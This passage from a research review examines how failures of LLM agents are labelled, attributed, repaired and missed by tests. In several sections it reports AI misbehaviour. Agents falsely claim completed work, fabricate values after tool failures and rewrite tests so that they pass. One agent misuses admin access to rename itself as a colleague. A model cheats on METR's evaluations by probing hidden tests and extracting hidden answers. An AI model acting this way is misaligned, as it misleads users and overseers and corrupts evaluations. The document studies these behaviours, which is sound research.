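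Large differences can hold despite many labeling errors. In MetaGPT, MAST's judge found disobeyed task specifications in 12 of 100 runs with one model and 94 of 100 with another, and no plausible error rate would reverse that order. Sowietzki and colleagues found that verification failures fell from 86% to 34% of primary labels. If 12.5% of runs were mislabeled and every error exaggerated the fall, the real figures would still be about 73% and 47%. However, they warn against comparing some categories directly, because an agent working alone can't ignore another agent's input.

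Small differences in how often a label appears are much weaker evidence than large ones. Shi and colleagues' judge labeled 23.2% to 27.3% of failed runs as wrong factual answers, depending on the model and the program around it. Agreement between the judge and people had a kappa of 0.51, so this four-point spread is no basis for ranking the models. The labels do support the conclusion that wrong answers were far more common than syntax errors, which never exceeded 1.4%.

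Even when annotators agree well, a comparison can still depend on how the primary label is chosen. In Beesetty's data, half of the failures had evidence for more than one category. Compositional collapse accounted for 26% to 76% of failures, depending on the order in which the program tested the categories. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models.

The judge's totals can also match people's by accident of the sample. When Beesetty had reviews for only six languages, the judge reported collapse in 62% of wrong answers and people reported it in 59%, though they often disagreed about which ones (kappa 0.28). With all eleven languages, the figures were 66% and 37%. The languages reviewed first were those in which the models performed best. A team comparing several agents therefore needs human labels for some runs from each agent, including the weakest,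 because a check on the pooled runs could hide the judge's failure on one agent.

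## Can the cause of a failure be found, and does that help to fix it?

Two annotators can agree that a team of agents never checked its work and still not know which step a developer should change. *Failure attribution* is the attempt to find that step. A person or a program is given the trace of a failed run and has to name the agent responsible and the *decisive step*, the one that caused the run to fail.

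### The counterfactual test

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define the decisive step by asking what would have happened if the agent had got it right. To apply the test, one keeps everything before a given step as it was, replaces the action at that step with a correct one, and lets the agents continue from there. If the new run succeeds, the step passes. Several steps may pass, so the definition picks the earliest:

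t* = min { t : correcting step t makes the run succeed }

The calendar run has several such steps. Suppose the run succeeds if the meeting moves to 14:00 and the guests are told the right time. The agent sent the same invalid date five times before it emailed anyone, and correcting either the first call or the fifth would have rescued the run. The definition applies to the first call, although a developer might learn more from the second, which the agent made after seeing an error message.

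Now suppose success also requires keeping the firm's price limit private. Correcting the date still leaves the price note in the email, and correcting the email still leaves the meeting at 10:00, so neither step passes. The agent's plan might pass if correcting it can include adding warnings about date formats and private notes, although the original plan contained no obvious error. Jin and colleagues require only that the corrected action be feasible and don't specify how much help it may contain.

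*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction can undo, which is that the decisive step is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. In the paper's example, three agents took 15 steps to look for the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The correct answer was a backtick, but the agents answered "k". At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The coordinating agent passed them on without checking at step 9, and an assistant made up a solution from them at step 12. The paper's attribution program, also called DCFA, picks step 12 as decisive.

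That choice is debatable, because with complete definitions at step 8 the assistant might have had no gap to fill. Wang, Wang and colleagues write that correcting step 8 or 9 would not have been enough, but this is a language model's prediction, since DCFA doesn't re-run the agents. A model first writes a corrected version of the trace. The program then builds a series of mixed traces, each of which joins the first *i* corrected steps to the original remainder, and a model predicts the final answer that each would lead to. The score for step *i* is the improvement over the previous mixed trace:

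ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

Here S is the similarity between the predicted answer and the correct one. The score measures how much correcting a step helps once every earlier step is correct, which may differ from the effect of correcting that step alone.

### The Who&When dataset

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, the usual test for attribution methods, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and other tools. For each run, human annotators labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, and added an explanation.

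In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question, and the traces average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a fixed, hand-designed team, and average about 52 steps.

The dataset's makers also tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive step. The model can read the whole trace at once, go through it one step at a time, or keep halving it until one step is left. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, the best methods in the original results averaged around 15% accuracy in finding the decisive step on ten-step traces, and almost zero on traces of nearly 100 steps.

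They also repeated the three methods with six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going step by step worked best, finding the right step an average of 28% of the time on the short traces and 13% on the long ones. When the models read a whole long trace at once, they found the right step less than 4% of the time. Jin and colleagues got about 6% by picking steps at random.

Naming the responsible agent is easier than naming the faulty step, because a run has far fewer agents than steps. In a team of four agents, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues report only step accuracy for this reason. A developer who learns that the web-browsing agent was at fault may still have dozens of its actions to read.

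### Better scores, and who made the labels

DCFA and ReCast improve on these results in different ways. DCFA asks a language model to list small errors in the trace, draw a graph of which steps depended on which, and guess the decisive step. DCFA then uses the mixed traces to check that step's neighbours in the graph.

ReCast uses a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than asking the model for an opinion. Jin and colleagues feed the trace to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, average its hidden states over each step, and measure how far each step lies from the average step in successful runs. A small network trained on labelled failures then scores the steps, and the step with the highest score is the prediction.

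| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| Step by step, average of six models | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| DCFA, best model for each set | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

DCFA looks better in the table than it would in practice, for two reasons. Its best scores come from different models, DeepSeek-R1 on the short traces and GPT-5 on the long ones, and its averages over all six models are 44.8% and 20.7%. DCFA also receives the correct answer to the question, which is reasonable on a benchmark, but a developer investigating a customer's complaint often doesn't have the answer. ReCast leads by about five runs out of 58 on the long traces, but it still misses the labelled step in two thirds of them, and these are the runs people would most like help with.

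#### Labels by vote

Jin and colleagues used the human labels in Who&When only to test ReCast. To train it, they collected 1,496 other failed runs and took most of the labels from language models. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read every trace and named the step that caused the failure. All the valid answers agreed in 766 runs, and two of the three agreed in another 346. Only the remaining 384 went to manual review.

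Models supplied about 74% of the training labels by reading whole traces at once, the method with the worst record on long runs. The three judges are much newer than most of the models in DCFA's comparison and are probably better at the task. But models can make the same mistakes, and ReCast would then learn those mistakes from their unanimous votes. The test on human labels makes the worst case unlikely, since a network that had learned only the judges' mistakes would hardly have reached 33%.

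#### Labels by injection

A third way to get a label is to cause the failure. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. The decisive step is known because the error was inserted there, and the change from success to failure comes close to the counterfactual test.

ReCast finds the inserted error in 91% of these runs, but it was trained on other runs from the same benchmark. The traces also average only six steps, so a random guess succeeds 26% of the time. An inserted error may also stand out more than a natural one. On TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures from the same two systems as Who&When, ReCast's accuracy was 36% for one system and 27% for the other. These figures are a better guide than 91% to the accuracy a developer could expect on a real trace.

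#### A crash behind the labels

Human labels have problems too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 26 of the 58 long runs in Who&When crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs, the program around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of the 25.

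This finding comes from a text search, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about causes. It doesn't prove that the 21 labels are wrong, because a mistake by the web-browsing agent may have ruined the run before the crash. But a decisive step is one whose correction would have led to success, and no correction to the web-browsing agent could have led to success if the filter would have stopped the orchestrator anyway. An attribution method that learns to blame the web-browsing agent will still score well on those runs.

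### Tracing later errors to an early one

AgentErrorTaxonomy, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts errors by the part of the agent where they occur: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. It also traces later errors back to an early one that caused them. In the calendar run, the malformed date would be an action error. The repeated calls would probably be a reflection error, because the agent didn't use what the tool had returned, and the false report would follow from both.

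An error that sets off others is not always the decisive step. Agents sometimes notice a bad start, recover from most of its effects, and then fail because of something else. Wang, Wang and colleagues prefer to look for the decisive step because they consider it the most useful one to fix. The module names are also useful in practice, since a developer would look in different code for a memory error than for an action error in the same trace.

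#### Where errors enter long runs

Wang, Wen and colleagues looked for the first error in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. To show why this is hard, they describe a run from another benchmark, set in a simulated company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of searching for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. An annotator would see an agent that did nothing for most of the run, but the error that caused this came much earlier.

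A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude read each trace and annotated it by filling in a form with 38 fields, including where the error began, what carried it forward and whether anything in the trace contradicted it. Each step it named had to exist in the trace, so readers can check the entries. No human annotated the same runs for comparison, so the findings on causes are one model's reading of the traces.

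By that reading, errors start early. In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. The most common origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), such as claiming to have checked something the agent never checked.

The step that the model identified as the origin of the failure matched the step that people had marked as decisive in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. It came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Wang, Wen and colleagues explain that the two labels are answers to different questions. In most of the 37 runs, a plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent was merely acting on it at the step that people had marked.

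That explanation casts doubt on some of the human labels. Correcting the assumption when it first appeared would often have made the later step go right too, and by definition the label belongs on the *earliest* step whose correction would rescue the run. In those cases, either the human labellers chose a step that was too late, Claude was wrong about the origin, or correcting the assumption would not have been enough. Only re-running the agents could show which, and nobody did. The labels are also doubtful in most of the 11 opposite cases, because the agents had repaired the error that people called decisive and a different error caused the failure.

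#### One label, five origins

Claude also assigned MAST modes to the runs, which gives a direct test of whether such a label identifies a cause. *Incorrect verification* applied to 44 runs with five kinds of origin:

| Origin of the error | Runs | What a better check would have examined |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The facts behind the decision |
| Fabrication | 16 | Where a claim came from |
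| Garbled handover between agents | 6 | Whether this was the task the user had set |
| Misread observation | 4 | The original observation |
| Defective instructions | 2 | The instructions themselves |

The last column is partly inference from the paper's examples. A developer who knows only that verification failed would probably add another checking agent. In the six runs where the handover was garbled, that agent might well approve an answer that was good but addressed the wrong question.

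In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trace before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Runs in which agents used such evidence well are more likely to have succeeded and would therefore be missing from this sample, so the figures don't measure how often agents ignore contradictions in general.

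Wang, Wen and colleagues also had Claude assess which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent judge that reads the neglected evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, more often than any other safeguard. Going back to a saved state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs it would not have been, because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, and the agent would have started again with the same fault. These results are opinions about what might have worked, since nobody built the safeguards and ran the agents again.

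### From a cause to a repair

Cemri and colleagues tested two changes to ChatDev, the simulated software company, while keeping the same model. Task success rose by 9.4 percentage points when they refined the definitions of the agents' roles, and by 15.6 points when they changed how the system organises the agents' work.

Since the model stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the design, which supports their view that design matters. The improvement is weaker evidence for the taxonomy, because a developer might try clearer roles and better organisation after reading a few traces without any labels, and the comparison was with an unmodified ChatDev. Testing whether the taxonomy helped would require comparing these changes with ones that developers of similar skill chose without it. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also reports that the MAST study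 found such measures insufficient on their own.

The 17 visible fixes that Li and colleagues found on GitHub allow a small test of whether a label points to the right place for a repair. The responsibility label did so for all ten non-agentic failures and four of the seven agentic ones, or 14 in total. Ignoring the labels and always looking outside the agent would have done almost as well, with 13 correct, because developers repaired all ten non-agentic failures and the other three agentic ones there.

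One extra success in 17 is too little to show whether the label helps. Li and colleagues call the exercise exploratory and leave the most important test for future work. That test would check whether developers make better repairs with the labels than with the symptoms alone.

#### Targeted repair or another try

An agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without any repair. Luan and colleagues therefore compared targeted repairs with simple repetition on their 536 failed runs of web tasks.

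A tool called SymTrace records every response from the model and from outside tools. To test a repair, it restarts the system and plays back the recorded responses up to a chosen step, then applies the repair and lets the agents continue live. Everything before the repair is the same as in the recorded run, so the agents can't avoid the failure by taking a different route from the start. This is close to the counterfactual test, except that the agents receive an instruction instead of a ready-made correct action.

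The targeted method uses rules and a language model to check each step for four symptoms derived from MAST. When a step looks suspicious enough, the system returns to that step and gives the agent an instruction that matches the symptom. For example, it tells an agent that repeats itself to choose an action that makes progress, and it tells one that has broken a constraint to find an alternative that respects it.

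| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| A second agent criticises the failed answer, then a full rerun | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| The system reflects on its failed answer, then a full rerun | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

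Targeted repair fixed 108 of the 536 failures in one attempt, while up to three plain reruns fixed 37. It also did best on each of the three systems tested. Both methods that gave advice only about the final answer did worse than rerunning without advice.

The result is the best evidence so far that knowing where and how a run went wrong helps repair it. But the targeted method differed from the random one both in how it chose the step and in giving advice matched to the symptom, and Luan and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. Testing good advice at a random step, or a suspicious step with no specific advice, would have helped show which mattered. All the runs used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four out of five failures remained.

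The method also worked without establishing a cause. A suspicious step only has to show a symptom of the original error, which may have occurred much earlier. Treating the symptom may be enough for a developer who wants the current run to finish, but it won't stop the same error from appearing in the next one.

#### When a repaired run proves little

A benchmark can accept an answer even when the underlying failure hasn't been repaired. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. None of the pages the agents extracted contained the weather records. After two of the repair methods, the system said it couldn't determine the figure. After a plain rerun, it answered 30%, which was correct, but acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this as a success.

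A run that succeeded can also fail by chance when it is repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even though the model's temperature, which controls how much its choices vary, was set to zero.

This makes the counterfactual test harder to apply than its definition suggests. If a properly corrected run succeeds only 48% of the time, as these repeats did, a researcher who re-runs it once will reject the right step 52% of the time. With five re-runs, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 4%, if the attempts are independent. But runs will sometimes succeed by chance after the wrong step is corrected, so the researcher has to compare success rates with and without the correction. Five re-runs at each step of a 50-step trace take 250 runs, not counting the runs needed for comparison.

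## What is missed when only failed runs are classified?

Most of the studies described so far start from a test's verdict. Shi and colleagues gave their annotators runs that a verifier had rejected, Luan and colleagues tried to repair runs that had failed, and Who&When contains nothing but failures. But a test can be wrong in both directions, so there are four combinations of what the agent did and what the test recorded:

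| | Recorded as passed | Recorded as failed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task properly | Genuine success | Correct work rejected |
| The agent didn't do the task properly | Hidden failure | Genuine failure |

Annotators who read only recorded failures, the right-hand column, miss hidden failures and look for an agent's mistake in runs where the test was wrong. Suppose a benchmark records 700 passes and 300 failures, but 70 of the passes are hidden failures and 60 of the failures are correct work. The annotators would read 60 runs with no agent failure to classify and miss 70 of the 310 real failures.

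Hidden failures may also differ in kind from recorded ones. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for them in tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that checks the final state of a database. They found that 27% to 78% of the recorded successes contained a violation, such as a skipped policy check or an invented communication, and called these runs "corrupt successes".

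*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed or what a file contains. A test that checks only the finished work won't detect the false description.

### How agents come to report unfinished work as done

An agent that falsely reports completion may have stopped early, skipped the check, checked badly, or contradicted what it had already seen. The first three are MAST modes.

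Agents often stop early when a task is long and tedious. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. Each collection fit within the model's context window, and the researchers hadn't broken any tools. The agents still left at least one file entirely unread in 68% of 1,140 runs.

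*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, gives an example of a skipped check. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the model had never run the version it delivered.

Bad checks are common in programming because agents write many of their own tests. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where agents keep building on their own code, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to match a test it had written, even though the correct standard was in its workspace. Passing such tests can be a poor predictor of correct code. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which has agents add features in stages, the agent's own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. So in roughly 35% of all stages, the code passed the agent's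 tests but failed the hidden ones.

In the remaining cases, the agent has already seen that its report is wrong. In *AgentSWE*, the grader found no matching citations for a Qwen3.6 model's web-research agent. One round later, the model described the agent as validated and said every citation resolved. All nine unsupported reports in that study claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were contradicted by the records.

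Some false reports begin when a tool fails without signalling it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents then assert a value the tool never returned, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state, cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

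### Why benchmarks catch false reports and users don't

A benchmark with good tests does not rely on the agent's closing message. If an airline agent says it has refunded $686 and the database shows no refund, the test marks the run as failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this example to show what happens without a test: the customer believes the message, and the failure stays hidden until the money fails to arrive. The Replit agent's false answer about recovery was dangerous for the same reason.

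Records of real use can also miss failures that nobody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Smyth et al., 2026) analyses 20,574 coding sessions, and inaccurate self-reports by agents make up 22.58% of the problems it identifies. Developers raised these problems, so the figure would leave out false reports that developers believed. The chat logs can also omit an agent's tool calls and file edits, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent did the work.

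A company without tests might use an LLM judge to find suspicious runs. Advani had five models, all from 2025 or earlier, judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges tended to rate runs as successful when they ended with a confident message, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier trained on the wording of past runs scored about 0.83 on new tasks, but only about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

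Advani also reports that people who review the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes if the classifier picks the runs and 13% if the best judge does. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can't find more than 22% of them.

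### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani measured false success on two benchmarks. The first was tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, with 9,876 runs by eight models. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a message that claimed success, which is 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures that claimed success varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani sorted the messages by phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with 91.5% of the labels. Some of the claims may have been true, because an agent might truthfully report one change and fail because it missed another.

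The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record (76%), the agent claimed success. Advani left out runs without a status and two agent designs that always record success when they finish. The models were also much older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests agents that control robots by writing code. It separates false claims from missing ones, because a run can hit its budget limit before the agent gives a verdict.

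| Study | Task | Runs counted | Claimed success or completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Customer service | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani | Personal apps | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 76% |
| *Multi-step SWE* | Programming in steps | Failed steps, from a sample of 2,157 reports | 52% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Robot control | Failed attempts in three setups | 15–34% |
| Smyth and colleagues | File review | 774 incomplete reviews | 53%, plus 28% that didn't mention the gap |

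The tasks, models and definitions differ too much for the rates to be averaged. Some of the variation also comes from the setting. On tau2-bench, false success accounted for 45% of failures in the airline tasks but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check discouraged false claims, but only one domain had it, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

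*Multi-step SWE* also gives the rate for successful work, which makes it possible to judge how well a report of completion predicts success. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. If half of all steps pass, such a report raises the probability of success only from 50% to 58% (73/125). Models differed greatly in how often they made such reports in failed steps, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 26% and Grok 4.7 at 82%.

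The ranking of models can also depend on whether leaving out that a review is incomplete counts as misleading. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the 12 models, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 59%. But Grok-4.6 often did not mention that its review was incomplete. When those cases also count as misleading, its rate rises to 76%, and Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate, still 59%.

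Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more (77%), but their users knew that someone still had to finish the review. Smyth and colleagues made the five scenarios deliberately demanding, so they warn against applying these rates to agent tasks in general.

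### Success by cheating

Agents can also cheat on a test and have the run recorded as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

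METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Detected cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Nothing (METR drops the attempts) | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

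METR considers none of these figures robust. Its standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

The agent's behaviour is identical in all three rows, so the whole spread comes from how the cheating attempts are classified. Each choice assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Dropping the attempts would be neutral only if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, and here it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

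METR's standard rule makes sense for a capability score because a model shouldn't get credit for work it didn't do. But "failed" is too broad a category for a failure taxonomy because a developer would respond differently to a model that couldn't solve a task than to one that stole the answer. Without a review for cheating, annotators who classify only failed runs wouldn't see the stolen answers, because the tests had recorded them as passes. They would also miss any cheating that METR didn't detect.

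### Correct work marked wrong

Flawed tests can also send correct work to the annotators. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company explains why it stopped reporting scores on a popular set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, which its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

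- In 49, the tests required details of the code that the agent had no way of knowing. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra functionality. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model had often failed and where bad tests are most likely. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of all 500, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

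OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed these and labelled 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731), while a separate group of engineers labelled 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. This can't be compared with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, because that figure covers only a sample of difficult problems.

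A task can also be broken because its tests check too little, so incomplete work passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. Models can pass for reasons that the tests don't reveal, too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it remembered an unstated requirement from the software's release notes.

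Flawed tests distort a failure taxonomy more as models improve. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests that reject correct work. A model that does half the tasks correctly will have 60 recorded failures, of which 10 are correct work (17%). A model that does 90% correctly will have 28 recorded failures, of which 18 are correct work (64%). Annotators who study only the better model's failures would mostly be looking at faults in the benchmark.

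The traces may not make it obvious that something other than the agent caused a failure. Shi and colleagues found four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark in which their software never triggered the events the verifier was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. An annotator could easily label those runs as timeouts or as cases where the agent didn't know when to stop. A missing function name is also ambiguous. In *FeatureArc*, the hidden tests failed to compile for 236 stages, often because of missing names or wrong data types, and the paper attributes 228 of those failures to the agent. In the `get_annotation` case, the test was at fault for a similar error.

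### Silent failures in one assistant

Agents in everyday use often do work that no test checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records failures that went unnoticed in one personal assistant between 9 April and 2 June 2026. The assistant, built on OpenClaw, runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and sends the results through messaging apps. The paper includes incidents in which the system had been failing while all its automated indicators showed it was healthy, provided the operators had completed a full investigation.

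Wu found 22 such incidents. They included at least 28 occurrences of one pattern, in which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a person in a form they could act on. Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the production computer rejected some characters, which stopped the monitoring script for seven days |
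| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without it for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A provider's quota ran out, but the alert said only "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Chained fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a false news analysis |
| Missed operational steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | Nobody added a finished job to the schedule, so it never ran |

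The false news analysis began with a malformed character that made a request fail. A logging function wrote the error messages into the place meant for notes that the next model would summarise. That model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*, because the system turns an error into convincing false content. A trace of only the final model call would show a model summarising the text it had been given.

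People reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because a failure they caught at once wouldn't have counted as silent. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest case, the operating system was blocking backups to an external disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, whose empty results looked normal.

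Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the system's existing governance checks wouldn't have fully prevented any of them, but that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence of 13. A list of past failures was therefore much more useful for preventing repeats than for predicting new kinds of failure.

The study covers one system with one operator on one computer, so its counts don't show how common each mechanism is elsewhere. Wu and an AI collaborator, Claude, classified the incidents without independent annotators or a kappa score. The operator was unusually attentive, which may have raised the share of failures that a person caught. The study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may be more than 60 days.

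The boundaries between the classes are also uncertain. The false news analysis belongs under fabrication, but it started with an error that the software mishandled. Wu describes fabrication as specific to systems built on language models, yet in one of the four incidents the model call had failed and ordinary code wrote the misleading output.

There is some evidence of similar failures in astrophysics research, a very different setting. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat tested CMBAgent, a system built for such research, on 18 tasks. When it had to answer in one attempt, its main failure was code that ran without errors but gave plausible, inaccurate results.

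## Which failures have no category?

Once somebody has noticed a hidden failure, an annotator still needs a label for it. *Coverage* is the share of observed failures that a taxonomy's categories can describe. Published percentages can't measure coverage because they are shares of the labels assigned, which always add up to 100% no matter how many failures annotators forced into the nearest category or left out.

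Researchers have tested the coverage of taxonomies in three ways. Some map one taxonomy onto another and look for categories without a counterpart. Some freeze a codebook and apply it to failures that were not used to write it. Others ask people to describe failures in their own words before showing them any categories, then check whether the descriptions fit the categories.

| Taxonomy | Failures | Test | Share without a category |
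|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 1,196 GitHub episodes | Mapping by type | 63% |
| MAST | 397 literature records | Mapping by type | 67% |
| MAST | 50 GitHub episodes | Judged one by one | 78% |
| Li and colleagues' 65 types | 69 records from later papers | Frozen codebook | 1.4% |
| Communication failures in debates | Errors that people described in 200 failed debates | Free description | 6.6% (fine labels), 1.9% (broad categories) |

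### MAST and the GitHub failures

Li and colleagues compared each of their 65 failure types with MAST's 14 modes. Types without a MAST counterpart account for 63% of the study's GitHub episodes and 67% of its literature records.

A mapping like this treats every episode of a type alike, so the researchers also judged 50 randomly chosen GitHub episodes individually. They found that MAST couldn't express 39 of them (78%), compared with 33 (66%) under the mapping. The two methods gave the same result for only 36 of the 50 episodes. The totals imply that, under both methods, 29 episodes had no suitable MAST mode and seven had one, which gives a kappa of about 0.32. It is therefore fairly safe to say that MAST leaves out most of these failures, but much less clear which ones.

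One could reply that Cemri and colleagues built MAST to study teams of agents, and an outage at a weather service isn't a coordination problem. Li and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their scheme mainly adds failures of tools, running software and outside services, while MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together. External tool failures seem almost certain to have no counterpart in MAST. If so, they alone account for 315 of the roughly 750 GitHub episodes outside it.

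But the reply is weaker for the literature records. Only 11 of those 397 are external tool failures, and MAST still has no counterpart for two thirds of the collection. People also apply MAST to agents that work alone, as Sebin and colleagues did after widening some of its definitions. The gaps matter for that use even if they were reasonable in the original study.

In the opposite direction, each of MAST's 14 modes matches at least one of the 65 types, which makes the 65 types look complete. But a match can lose information. For example, if *information withholding* and *ignored other agent's input* both matched the same broad type, a developer couldn't tell from that type whether one agent never sent a message or another agent ignored it.

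### A frozen codebook and its general codes

Li and colleagues then tested their scheme by freezing the codebook and repeating their literature search for July 2025 to 24 September 2026. Twelve new papers qualified and supplied 69 failure records, of which 68 fitted an existing type. The researchers consider the exception, which concerned "context collapse", a candidate for a new type, but they didn't need a new workflow stage, capability or family of types.

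This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The records came from papers rather than new incidents, and researchers tend to describe failures in their field's vocabulary, which also supplied the first version of the codebook. Records from the same paper are likely to be similar, so 69 records from 12 papers provide less evidence than 69 unrelated failures would.

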